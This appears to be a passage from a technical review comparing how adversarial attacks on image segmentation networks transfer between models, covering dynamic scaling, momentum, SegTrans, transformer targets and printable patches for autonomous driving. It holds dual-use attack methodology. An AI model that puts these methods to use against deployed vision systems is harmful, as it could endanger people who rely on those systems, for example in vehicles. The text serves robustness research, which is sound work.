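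### Averaging over random alterations

Arnab and colleagues had found that JPEG compression, blur and colour changes made a perturbation much weaker. They then let the attacker prepare for the change. At each step the attacker draws ten random versions of the alteration $r$, computes a gradient through each, and steps along the average:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\nabla_{x_t} L(r(x_t),\,y_t)\big)\Big)$$

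The minus sign appears because the attack is targeted. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the researchers ran the network on the compressed image but passed the gradient back as though compression had left the image unchanged.

The table gives the IoU ratio of the multiscale DeepLabv2, which is its mIoU under attack as a percentage of its clean mIoU of 73.9. Each column is a different attack, named after the image transformation it averaged over.

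| Alteration at test time | No averaging | JPEG | Blur | Colour jitter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 33 |
| JPEG | 65 | 27 | 42 | 23 | 24 |
| Blur | 59 | 43 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Colour jitter | 45 | 54 | 53 | 21 | 22 |
| Greyscale | 34 | 68 | 67 | 43 | 18 |

An attacker who knows how the image will be altered removes nearly all of the protection the alteration provides. With JPEG compression, the network scored 65% when the attack was computed without accounting for the compression and 27% when the attack averaged over it.

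Preparing an attack for one alteration doesn't always help with another. The attack that averaged over JPEG left greyscale images at 68%, twice the 34% left by the unprepared attack. The colour attacks carried over much better, and both did slightly more damage to JPEG images than the attack made for JPEG. Greyscale conversion mixes the three colour channels with random weights, so a perturbation that raises red and lowers green partly cancels out. The patterns that survive are probably changes in overall brightness, which JPEG preserves better than colour.

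The surrogate and the target are again the same network, so the experiment does not show that a less fragile perturbation transfers better to a different network.

### Dynamic scaling

Gu and colleagues tested transfer between networks directly. Their attack, dynamic scaling, resizes the image by a new random factor $s$ at each step and resizes the label map with it:

$$L = \frac{1}{H_sW_s}\sum_{i=1}^{H_sW_s} -\log p_i\big(\psi_s(y)_i \,\big|\, \psi_s(x_t)\big), \qquad s \sim \text{Uniform}[1-\lambda,\; 1+\lambda]$$

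Here $\psi_s$ is the resizing operation and $H_s \times W_s$ is the resized image's size. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, an image 513 pixels wide is resized to a width between 257 and 770 pixels. The gradient passes back through the resizing, so the perturbation stays at the original size and within the usual budget.

A photograph of a cat is still labeled "cat" after it is resized, so attacks on classifiers can resize the image without changing the label. Segmentation assigns a label to each pixel, so the label map has to be resized with the image. If a car spans columns 200 to 300 and the image shrinks by half, the car moves to columns 100 to 150. With the old label map, some car pixels would carry the label "road". Raising the loss at those pixels lowers the network's score for road, which doesn't help hide the car.

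The table shows IoU ratios in percent, first for the plain attack and then for dynamic scaling. A dash marks a target with the same backbone as the surrogate.

| Dataset | Surrogate | FCN8s VGG-16 | PSPNet ResNet-50 | PSPNet ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | FCN8s VGG-16 | – | 38 → 16 | 51 → 26 | 41 → 12 | 51 → 29 |
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet ResNet-50 | 64 → 29 | – | 47 → 20 | – | 48 → 23 |
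| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 38 → 28 | – | 28 → 16 | – | 28 → 17 |
| Cityscapes | FCN8s VGG-16 | – | 28 → 6 | 36 → 12 | 34 → 6 | 36 → 12 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet ResNet-50 | 41 → 18 | – | 38 → 13 | – | 41 → 14 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 37 → 18 | – | 34 → 13 | – | 35 → 11 |

On average, dynamic scaling reduces the share of its performance that the target network keeps under attack from 43% to 22% on Pascal VOC and from 36% to 12% on Cityscapes. The largest relative improvement on Pascal VOC is for attacks transferred from FCN8s to DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50, where dynamic scaling lowers the target's mIoU from 31.95 to 9.69.

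The FCN8s rows give the fairest comparison because both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. In the ResNet rows, the plain attack ran for only 5 steps. With dynamic scaling, transfer from the ResNets was already good by step 200 and kept improving up to 10,000 steps.

Scaling also helped on FCN8s, where the plain attack never declined, so overfitting in the sense of a late decline can't explain the whole gain. Gu and colleagues attribute the rest to differences between networks in the scales at which they recognise objects.

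In the test of the scaling range, with a PSPNet surrogate and an FCN8s target, a range of only $\lambda = 0.1$ improved transfer by a large margin. Wider ranges helped further up to 0.5 and made little difference beyond it. At 0.1, an image 513 pixels wide varies only between about 462 and 564 pixels. A 10% change in size should have little effect on networks trained on objects of many sizes, but resampling the image disturbs any pattern that depends on exact pixels. Fragile detail therefore seems a better explanation for the early gain than mismatched object sizes, although both could contribute to the gain between 0.1 and 0.5. If the run without scaling also lasted 1,000 steps, part of the early gain came from avoiding overfitting.

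The same distinction may explain why Arnab and colleagues' multiscale perturbation closed only about a tenth of the gap between transfer and a direct attack. Gu and colleagues' dynamic scaling closed 77% of the gap from FCN8s to DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50. A perturbation computed at three fixed sizes can still fit the details of those three images, which is much harder across 1,000 random sizes. But Gu and colleagues also enlarged images and took many more steps, so separating these effects would require a run of 1,000 steps at three fixed scales.

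Dynamic scaling also makes the attack work on the surrogate itself at different scales. Based on the same estimated clean scores as in the fixed-scale test, the PSPNet keeps about 4% of its clean score at 75% scale, compared with 73% under the plain attack. At 50% scale it keeps about 30%, compared with 88%. Few attack steps use a scale close to 50% because it is at the edge of the range.

Dynamic scaling achieves little against adversarially trained targets. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet and a DeepLabv3 trained this way, both with ResNet-50. The plain attack left them at 83 to 92%, and dynamic scaling left them at 81 to 91%.

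### Input diversity, gradient smoothing and momentum

Attacks on classifiers already used similar ideas. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that transforms the image with probability $p$ at each step, by resizing it to a random size and padding it with zeros at random positions. At $p = 0$ the attack is iterative FGSM. It transfers best at $p = 1$, but is then less effective against the surrogate because it never uses the unaltered image. Rotation and flipping worked less well than resizing and padding.

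The benefit of resizing depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that it hurts transfer between classifiers when the surrogate is adversarially robust. This makes sense if resizing mainly removes fragile detail, since a robust surrogate should produce less of it.

Translation-invariant attacks shift the image instead. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted to fool classifiers with built-in defences, which rely on different image regions from ordinary classifiers. They started from a weighted loss over shifted copies $T_{ij}(x)$ of the image:

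$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(T_{ij}(x),\,y\big)$$

Averaging over shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction would require 441 gradients per step. The attack needs only one because it relies on the assumption that such small shifts leave the gradient almost unchanged. The average then reduces to that gradient blurred with a kernel $W$ that holds the weights, and the attacker steps along $\text{sign}(W * \nabla_x L)$.

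Blurring removes fine patterns from the gradient. One of the kernels in Dong and colleagues' paper, for shifts of at most one pixel, is

$$W = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the kernel gives $(4 - 8 + 4)/16 = 0$ at every position away from the border. The attack can therefore no longer follow a checkerboard gradient. Shrinking an image by averaging also removes this pattern.

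Blurring the gradient as a shortcut for averaging over shifted images is not justified for segmentation. Suppose a network's label map shifts exactly as the image does, and the attacker shifts the true labels too. The gradient for the shifted image is then the original gradient shifted by the same amount. Undoing the shift recovers the original gradient, so averaging over shifts changes nothing. Real networks follow shifts only approximately, but blurring the gradient of a segmentation loss is still best understood as a way to filter out fine detail.

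Momentum steps along a running total $g$ of past gradients, each divided by its overall size, and does not transform the image. Lin and colleagues introduced the Nesterov version, NI-FGSM. Their companion "scale-invariant" attack scales the pixel values, not the image size, so it is unrelated to Gu and colleagues' method.

He and colleagues combined Nesterov momentum with both image methods:

$$x^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$$

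$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{W * \nabla L(T(x^{nes}),y)}{\lVert W * \nabla L(T(x^{nes}),y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $x^{nes}$ is the look-ahead image on which NI-FGSM computes its gradient, $T$ is random resizing and padding, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. As written, the formula transforms the image but not the label map $y$, which would misalign the two, though the code may correct for this.

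### Conflicting results for smoothing

Park and colleagues tested the three methods separately and got different results from He and colleagues. The table gives average IoU ratios in percent. The ResNet columns cover pairs of one ResNet-50 and one ResNet-101 network, and the FCN columns cover attacks from ResNet surrogates on an FCN with VGG-16.

| Attack | VOC, ResNets: He | VOC, ResNets: Park | VOC, FCN: He | VOC, FCN: Park | Cityscapes, ResNets: He | Cityscapes, ResNets: Park |
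|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51 | 70 | 87 | 78 | 33 | 26 |
| Input diversity | 36 | 41 | 77 | 65 | 23 | 31 |
| Gradient smoothing | 48 | 82 | 80 | 63 | 30 | 47 |
| Nesterov momentum | 32 | 44 | 66 | 58 | 16 | 22 |
| All three combined | 26 | – | 49 | – | 13 | – |

Momentum helped in every column. Input diversity helped in every case on Pascal VOC, but the two groups disagree about Cityscapes. He and colleagues write that input diversity transfers poorly there, although it beat PGD on all six pairs in their results.

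The results conflict most on smoothing. In He and colleagues' experiments, it slightly strengthened attacks between ResNets on both datasets, but with the FCN as the surrogate on Pascal VOC, it raised the score left to the ResNet targets by about 4 points. It made Park and colleagues' attacks much weaker, leaving scores of 82% instead of 70% on Pascal VOC and 47% instead of 26% on Cityscapes.

The width of the kernel is a likely reason. On Pascal VOC, smoothing raised the average score of Park and colleagues' surrogates after the attack from 12% to 27%, while He and colleagues' ResNet surrogates stayed near 13%. A wider kernel would have this effect, since it removes more of the gradient's detail. He and colleagues say the choice of kernel limits this attack. On Cityscapes, however, Park and colleagues' surrogates still fell to about 3% with smoothing, so a surrogate's score after the attack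 doesn't show how much useful detail the smoothing removed.

Both groups found that smoothing helps ResNet surrogates attack the FCN. In Park and colleagues' results, smoothing also made the same perturbations less effective against other ResNets and more effective against VGG-16. Fine detail is therefore not always specific to the surrogate. ResNets of different depths seem to share some of it, so an attack that discards it transfers less well between them.

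### SegTrans

Song and colleagues designed SegTrans to break up context, which they believe lets a network repair damaged predictions. The attack divides the image into 16 equal cells, keeps one randomly placed square of 32 × 32 pixels in each cell and sets everything else to black. On a 512 × 512 image, that leaves 6% of the pixels visible. Each step uses five such masks $m_j$ and raises the summed loss

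$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\big((x+\delta) \odot m_j,\; y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $L_{CE}$ is the usual per-pixel loss. The label map stays complete, so the perturbation in a visible square also raises the loss at black pixels whose predictions depend on that square. A pixel that is black in all five copies receives no gradient in that step. Over ten steps the masks land in different places and gradually cover the picture.

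Performance levelled off at 4 cells and was best at 16. The best square was 32 pixels wide, and larger ones did worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to redundant information. Going from five masked copies to ten changed the mIoU by less than 1%. These results are consistent with SegTrans working by breaking up context, but they are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that random masks, like random sizes, stop the perturbation from fitting one exact image. Comparing SegTrans with random alterations that leave the context intact, at the same perturbation size, would distinguish between the two explanations.

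In Song and colleagues' comparison with other attacks, D-Scaling and A-FGSM have identical scores for all three surrogates against the Pascal VOC DeepLabv3+ target, which looks like a copying error. They cite Gu and colleagues' paper for D-Scaling, yet list the attack among those designed for classifiers. If D-Scaling is dynamic scaling, it apparently ran for ten steps instead of 1,000, so its scores are weak evidence of how the method performs at full length.

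The next table gives the results as average IoU ratios, in percent, over six surrogate–target pairs per dataset. Dashes replace averages that contain the duplicated scores. The typical change, on the 0 to 255 scale, is calculated from the average peak signal-to-noise ratio over four surrogate architectures. EBAD is an attack that uses a weighted sum of several surrogates' losses and adjusts the weights as it runs.

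| Attack | VOC: typical change | VOC: IoU ratio | Cityscapes: typical change | Cityscapes: IoU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3 | 60 | 3.2 | 52 |
| D-Scaling | 3.3 | – | 3.2 | 38 |
| EBAD | 3.3 | 45 | 3.2 | 27 |
| PGD with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 6.2 | 43 | 6.3 | 34 |
| A-FGSM | 6.4 | – | 6.4 | 31 |
| SegTrans | 7.6 | 32 | 7.5 | 15 |

SegTrans lowered scores the most on both datasets. On Cityscapes, its reported loss with the FCN surrogate is 60.59 points against DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101, almost the same as the 60.60 listed beside it for a ResNet-50 target. With the other two surrogates, the ResNet-101 target lost about 54 points. If the 60.59 is an error and the true loss is about 54, the average score on Cityscapes would be less than two points higher.

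### Perturbation size

SegTrans also made the largest perturbations. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{d}$$

where $d$ is the typical change, or more exactly the root mean square change. With a budget of 8, $d$ cannot exceed 8, so the PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 decibels. PGD's 37.7 decibels correspond to a typical change of 3.3 levels and SegTrans's 30.6 to about 7.5. SegTrans used nearly the whole budget at almost every pixel, while PGD used less than half of it.

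Momentum enlarges perturbations because it can keep steps moving in the same direction when the gradient's sign alternates. Suppose the gradient at one colour value alternates between +3 and −1, and each step has size 2. PGD uses only the current gradient's sign, so it moves up 2 and down 2 in turn and is back where it began after ten steps. With momentum and no fading, the running total is 3, 2, 5, 4 and so on. Because the total stays positive, every step goes up, and the value reaches the limit of 8 after four steps.

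Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm*, measured how much the typical size of an attack's changes affects transfer between ImageNet classifiers. With a budget of 16, PGD's typical change was about 7 and that of the momentum and Nesterov attacks about 12. They ran seven attacks on four surrogates and tested the resulting images on nine other classifiers. Adding a loss term that rewards larger changes improved transfer in every case, even though each attack stopped at the same surrogate loss as before. When they instead stopped all seven attacks at a typical change of 15, almost all transferred about equally well.

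That result is limited because the seven attacks differ in how they turn gradients into steps, and none of them transforms the image while the attack is computed. With a typical change of 15 under a limit of 16, the attacks also have little freedom beyond the sign of each change. The concern is still current, though, as *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites a benchmark of 23 classifier attacks in which many strong ones were more visible than PGD at the same budget.

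The size of a perturbation does not by itself determine how well it transfers. In He and colleagues' experiments, FGSM's typical change was 7.9, compared with 5.8 for the Nesterov attack. Yet their ResNet targets on Pascal VOC scored 66% under FGSM and 32% under the Nesterov attack.

Comparing attacks that change pixel values by the same amount shows what the image transformations contribute. In He and colleagues' tests with ResNet surrogates, PGD and input diversity both changed pixel values by about 2.6, but the ResNet targets' ratio on Pascal VOC was 51% under PGD and 36% under input diversity. Adding input diversity and smoothing to Nesterov momentum kept the typical change at 5.8 and lowered the ratio from 32% to 26% on the ResNets and from 66% to 49% on the FCN. With the FCN as the surrogate, however, the combination was no better than momentum alone.

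Gu and colleagues matched their attacks only on the budget, so part of dynamic scaling's gain could come from larger perturbations. If D-Scaling is the same method, its results suggest that the gain doesn't come from size. It lowered the Cityscapes average from 52 to 38% with perturbations as small as PGD's.

Tests of SegTrans at smaller budgets give a rough estimate of how much of its advantage over PGD comes from larger perturbations. Song and colleagues attacked a DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 on Pascal VOC from three ResNet-50 surrogates. At a budget of 8, the target's mIoU averaged 50% under PGD and 20% under SegTrans. At a budget of 4, SegTrans lowered the target's mIoU by an average of at least 48.43 points, to 36% or less. Its typical change at that budget cannot exceed 4, which is close to PGD's 3.3 at a budget of 8. By this estimate, a little under half of SegTrans's 30-point advantage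 remains when the perturbations are of similar size.

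## Convolutional surrogates against SegFormer and other transformer segmenters

In nearly all the experiments so far, both the surrogate and the target had convolutional backbones. Park and colleagues also ran their attacks between ResNet networks and two transformer segmenters, SegFormer and Mask2Former, on Cityscapes. PGD perturbations made on a ResNet network barely lowered either transformer's score, while those made on SegFormer cut the ResNet networks' scores by about half.

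### Inside SegFormer and Mask2Former

SegFormer first turns the image into a grid of patch vectors using a convolution whose 7 × 7 filter moves 4 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap. The original vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into separate squares, often 16 × 16 pixels. SegFormer has three more overlapping convolutions, each of which halves the grid's height and width. It therefore works at four resolutions, with one position for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels in each direction.

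At each resolution, the network updates the vectors by attention. It computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the vector at position $i$, and the new vector is a weighted sum of values from the whole grid:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights depend on the image, whereas a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. A full Cityscapes image has 131,072 positions at the first resolution, too many to compare every pair, so SegFormer merges keys and values over 8 × 8 squares, which leaves 2,048 of each. It merges less at the later resolutions, which also leaves 2,048.

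Each block also contains a 3 × 3 convolution after the attention step, which gives the network information about position. The decoder enlarges the four grids to a common size, joins them and predicts the labels with linear layers. Attention collects information from the whole image from the first block onwards, so SegFormer has no dilated convolutions or context module. It comes in six sizes, B0 to B5, and Park and colleagues used the smallest.

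Their Mask2Former has a Swin-S backbone. Swin cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches and computes attention only within small windows, which it shifts in every second layer so that information can pass between them. Mask2Former's decoder then produces a set of regions. Region $q$ has a probability $p_q(c)$ for each class and a soft mask $m_q(i)$ over the pixels, and the score of class $c$ at pixel $i$ is

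$$s_c(i) = \sum_q p_q(c)\,m_q(i)$$

An attack can change a pixel's label by moving a mask or by changing a region's class, which relabels every pixel in the region at once.

### Park and colleagues' results in both directions

PGD perturbations made on a PSPNet with ResNet-50 lowered SegFormer's mIoU from 60.58 to 48.92 (81% of its original value) and Mask2Former's from 68.24 to 59.66 (87%). Perturbations made on SegFormer lowered the PSPNet's mIoU from 64.62 to 29.94 (46%), and those made on Mask2Former lowered it to 39.41 (61%).

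The next table gives IoU ratios in percent for six of the attacks. "ResNets" stands for the average over PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones.

| Attack | ResNets to other ResNets | ResNets to SegFormer | ResNets to Mask2Former | SegFormer to ResNets | SegFormer to Mask2Former | Mask2Former to ResNets | Mask2Former to SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26 | 82 | 88 | 52 | 71 | 66 | 81 |
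| CosPGD | 33 | 83 | 88 | 52 | 75 | 66 | 81 |
| Nesterov momentum | 22 | 73 | 72 | 52 | 64 | 71 | 76 |
| Input diversity | 31 | 85 | 80 | 68 | 69 | 81 | 84 |
| Gradient smoothing | 47 | 86 | 85 | 80 | 81 | 91 | – |
| FSPGD | 7 | 65 | 65 | 26 | 58 | 32 | 61 |

The dash replaces a value that is probably a copying error, because it repeats the one for a DeepLabv3 target. SegPGD and RP-PGD gave results close to CosPGD's, but each has an entry that looks like a misprint, one of them an mIoU of 490.6.

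The clean scores are low for Cityscapes. In another study, a SegFormer scored 80.43 and a PSPNet 77.83, though on only 150 of the 500 validation images. Park and colleagues don't state an input size. They write that they kept each model's standard evaluation resolution, and the low scores suggest that the networks received reduced images. If the sizes also differed between networks, the attacked images had to be resized between surrogate and target, and resizing alone can make a perturbation almost harmless. This could have weakened transfer between the ResNets and the transformers in both directions, so it would not easily explain why one direction is so much worse.

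### Remedies across the two designs

Momentum helped perturbations from ResNets transfer to both transformers, lowering SegFormer's ratio by 9 points and Mask2Former's by 16. In the other direction, it made no difference to transfer from SegFormer and slightly worsened transfer from Mask2Former.

Input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image, is even less dependable. It helped ResNet perturbations against Mask2Former but not against SegFormer, which kept 85% of its score with input diversity and 82% without it. When the surrogate was a transformer, input diversity weakened the attack on the ResNets, which kept about 15 percentage points more of their scores. It also weakened the attack on the surrogate itself, with SegFormer keeping 15% of its score, compared with 2% under PGD.

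FSPGD, which attacks features in the surrogate's backbone, was the best attack in every column. Its perturbations from ResNets left other ResNets with 7% of their score but left each transformer with 65% on average. Perturbations from a PSPNet with ResNet-101 left Mask2Former with 54%, while those from the other three ResNet networks left it with 69%. FSPGD's largest gains over PGD, in percentage points, were in attacks from transformers on ResNets. The ResNets kept 26% of their score instead of 52% when SegFormer was the surrogate, and 32% instead of 66% when it was Mask2Former.

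Park and colleagues take these results as evidence that attacks on output losses fail when the surrogate and target belong to different families. The CosPGD results fit this, since it was no better than PGD in any column. But momentum also uses the ordinary output loss, and it achieved about half of FSPGD's gain against SegFormer and 70% of its gain against Mask2Former.

### Image transformations with aligned labels

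Liang and Pun (2026) found much stronger transfer to SegFormer in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, which adapts four attacks designed for classifiers. These attacks use momentum and, at each step, average the gradient over several randomly transformed copies of the image. When a transformation moved pixels, Liang and Pun moved the labels to match, as dynamic scaling does for resizing.

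They trained nine networks on Cityscapes with a single recipe, which removes some of the differences that confound other comparisons. The images were 768 × 768 pixels and the budget was 10. SegFormer-B2, which is larger than the version Park and colleagues used, had a clean mIoU of 71.94. The other transformer, DPT, has a ViT backbone with 16 × 16 patches and scored 62.98.

The table shows IoU ratios in percent for two surrogates, DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 and SegFormer-B2. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, SIA mixes several kinds of transformation, and DEM resizes the image to several scales.

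| Attack | DeepLabv3 to DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3 to SegFormer | DeepLabv3 to DPT | SegFormer to DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | SegFormer to DeepLabv3+ ResNet-101 | SegFormer to DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 49 | 72 | 85 | 61 | 65 | 77 |
| BSR, labels fixed | 63 | 63 | 73 | 55 | 57 | 67 |
| BSR, labels moved | 14 | 21 | 41 | 21 | 28 | 46 |
| SIA, labels fixed | 18 | 29 | 51 | 32 | 38 | 54 |
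| SIA, labels moved | 6 | 12 | 37 | 14 | 19 | 38 |
| DEM, labels fixed | 9 | 22 | 35 | 17 | 26 | 42 |
| DEM, labels moved | 6 | 17 | 31 | 12 | 19 | 34 |

Perturbations generated on a ResNet-50 network with SIA and moved labels left SegFormer at 12%. SegFormer therefore shares enough weaknesses with convolutional networks for a transferred attack to severely degrade its performance, but SegPGD does not exploit them.

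Moving the labels mattered most for BSR. With the labels fixed, BSR failed even on its own surrogate and left the DeepLabv3 at 56%, a figure that fell to 6% when the labels moved. This might explain the poor results of input diversity in Park and colleagues' experiments, if their version also left the label map in place. It is probably only a partial explanation, because DEM also resizes the image and worked well even with fixed labels.

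The comparison with SegPGD exaggerates what the transformations contribute. Unlike SegPGD, the four attacks use momentum, so their perturbations were probably larger. A baseline with momentum but no transformations would show how much of the gain comes from the transformations.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues also attacked two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, which has a plain ViT backbone, along with eight convolutional networks. Their method, BMAT, starts the attack from a learned perturbation. To learn it, the attacker repeatedly attacks a temporary copy of the surrogate, whose weights change at each step to resist the attack, and adjusts the perturbation using feedback from a second network. They report that BMAT reduces mIoU by 43.7% on Cityscapes and 46.4% on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. These headline figures do not separate the transformers from the convolutional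 networks. The second network may also account for some of the gain, since attacking several networks at once usually helps transfer.

### Direct attacks on transformer segmenters

SegFormer and Mask2Former are vulnerable to white-box attacks, so the weak transfer to them is not simply due to robustness. PGD left SegFormer with 1.7% of its score and Mask2Former with 0.7%, compared with about 3% for the ResNet networks. In Liang and Pun's study, SegPGD similarly reduced SegFormer-B2 to 0.9%.

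Attacks that only query the network support the same conclusion. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can submit images and see the predicted labels, but not the probabilities or the weights. The attack adds horizontal or vertical stripes to the image, in which every value is +8 or −8. It keeps the pattern that lowers mIoU the most, then flips the sign of progressively narrower bands and keeps each flip that lowers mIoU further.

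A simple baseline, included for comparison, adds random noise in small steps and keeps each step that lowers mIoU. The table gives IoU ratios in percent after 200 queries per image. MaskFormer is the predecessor of Mask2Former.

| Network | Cityscapes, random noise | Cityscapes, stripes | ADE20K, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 45 | 4 | 24 |
| PSPNet | 61 | 3 | 26 |
| DeepLabv3 | 68 | 2 | 27 |
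| MaskFormer | 53 | 4 | 27 |
| SegFormer | 70 | 22 | 64 |

SegFormer was the most resistant network, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its attention layers. They attribute MaskFormer's collapse to the convolutional structure of its backbone. But even SegFormer lost more than three quarters of its score on Cityscapes, and ten queries were enough to bring it down to 23%.

Park and colleagues' PGD perturbations, computed on ResNets, left their SegFormer at 82% with the same budget of 8. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because they used different weights and a querying attacker gets feedback on each image. Still, a search with no surrogate did far more damage than gradients from a ResNet. One likely reason is that the stripes use the full budget at every pixel, while PGD usually uses less than half of it.

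### Explanations for the asymmetry

Perturbations may transfer better from SegFormer to ResNets than the other way round because SegFormer is a better surrogate or because ResNets are easier targets. Testing both surrogates on a third network helps distinguish these explanations.

SegFormer was a better surrogate than the ResNets against Mask2Former, which kept 71% of its score under PGD from SegFormer and 88% under PGD from the ResNets. Mask2Former was no better than the ResNets against SegFormer, which kept 81% of its score under attack from Mask2Former and 82% under attack from the ResNets. Five of Liang and Pun's convolutional targets had backbones unlike either surrogate's (EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, Xception and VGG-16). Under SegPGD, these five kept 53% of their scores on average with the DeepLabv3 as the surrogate and 52% with SegFormer. SegFormer had a small advantage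 against DPT, which kept 77% with SegFormer as the surrogate and 85% with the DeepLabv3.

SegFormer is therefore at least as good a surrogate as a ResNet network, but its advantage is too small to explain gaps of 30 points. Much of the asymmetry in Park and colleagues' results must come from their ResNet targets. Their experiments with DAG also support this. DAG perturbations made on SegFormer left SegFormer itself with 84% of its score but left the PSPNet with ResNet-50 at 32%, lower than PGD did. With Mask2Former as the surrogate, DAG left Mask2Former at 96% and the PSPNet at 47%.

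If a perturbation damages an unrelated network more than its own surrogate, a close fit to the surrogate can't explain that damage. These ResNets are apparently sensitive to many kinds of disturbance, at least on Cityscapes. Park and colleagues did not try random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage depends on the surrogate. They also didn't run the transformers on Pascal VOC, where their ResNets were much harder to attack.

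The size of the asymmetry varies with the networks and the attack. With SegPGD, Park and colleagues' SegFormer kept 84% under perturbations from a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50, and the DeepLabv3 kept 53% under perturbations from the SegFormer. Liang and Pun's figures for the same kind of pair are 72% and 61%. The difference nearly disappears under their stronger attacks. With BSR and moved labels, both networks kept 21%, and with SIA, the SegFormer kept 12% and the DeepLabv3 14%.

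That pattern fits the idea that plain attacks on ResNets produce perturbation details that transfer only to other ResNets. Random transformations remove those details, which also removes the asymmetry. Attacks on transformers might produce fewer such details, but nobody has compared the fine and coarse parts of perturbations from the two kinds of surrogate.

The amount of convolution inside a transformer may also affect how well attacks transfer to it. Attacks from a ResNet transferred better to SegFormer, which has overlapping patches and a convolution in every block, than to DPT, whose ViT backbone has neither. DPT kept at least 31% under every attack in Liang and Pun's comparison. Classifiers show a similar order: in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ViT resisted plain attacks from a ResNet-50 better than Swin did. But DPT and SegFormer differ in many other ways, including size and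 pretraining, so a more direct test would be to train SegFormer with and without its small convolutions, from the same starting weights where possible.

Transformers are hard targets for ResNet surrogates in classification as well as segmentation, so the poor transfer is not entirely specific to segmentation. In the same benchmark, the Swin classifier kept the rough equivalent of a 73% mIoU at a budget of 16, and Mask2Former with a Swin backbone kept 88% at a budget of 8.

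### Adversarial patches

A patch attack changes a small part of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. An attacker could print the patch and place it in a real scene. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch for each of seven networks. Six were fast convolutional networks and one was SegFormer.

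Each 200 × 200 pixel patch sat at the centre of the image and covered 1.9% of a Cityscapes frame. Shekhar and colleagues trained each patch on 2,975 street scenes, randomly rescaled, cropped and flipped. They raised the loss only at pixels that the network still labelled correctly. The table gives mIoU on the 500 validation images, with a patch of random noise as the baseline. The last column gives each network's lowest score under a patch made for any of the other six.

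| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Share kept | Worst patch from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 90% | 86.29 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 85% | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 88% | 89.82 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 95% | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 91% | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 44% | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 55% | 80.97 |

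No patch lowered another network's score by more than a quarter of a point beyond what random noise did. This held even among the three PIDNets, which differ mainly in size. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that patches made for one network have minimal effect on other networks, whether convolutional or transformer.

For five of the seven networks, this is weak evidence about transfer. Their patches lowered the score of even the network they were made for by no more than 15%, so there was little effect that could transfer. The patches for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer are more informative, because each cut its own network's score by roughly half or more but had no measurable effect on the other networks.

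SegFormer lost more to its own patch than five of the six convolutional networks lost to theirs, which again shows that weak transfer to a network does not mean the network is robust. However, SegFormer's patch was trained for about 45,000 updates, compared with 15,000 for the others, because Shekhar and colleagues had to process its images one at a time. In their example images, patches on convolutional networks mostly changed nearby labels, while SegFormer's patch also turned distant sky and vegetation into buildings. Attention can carry a local change across the whole image, much as PSPNet's pyramid pooling does.

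*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found considerable transfer, using a stop-sign patch whose effect changes when a traffic cone stands nearby. In one scenario, the network labels the sign correctly until the cone appears, then labels it as a building. In the other two, it labels the sign as a traffic light until the cone appears, then labels it either as a building or correctly. An attack counts as successful only if the network gives the intended labels both with and without the cone.

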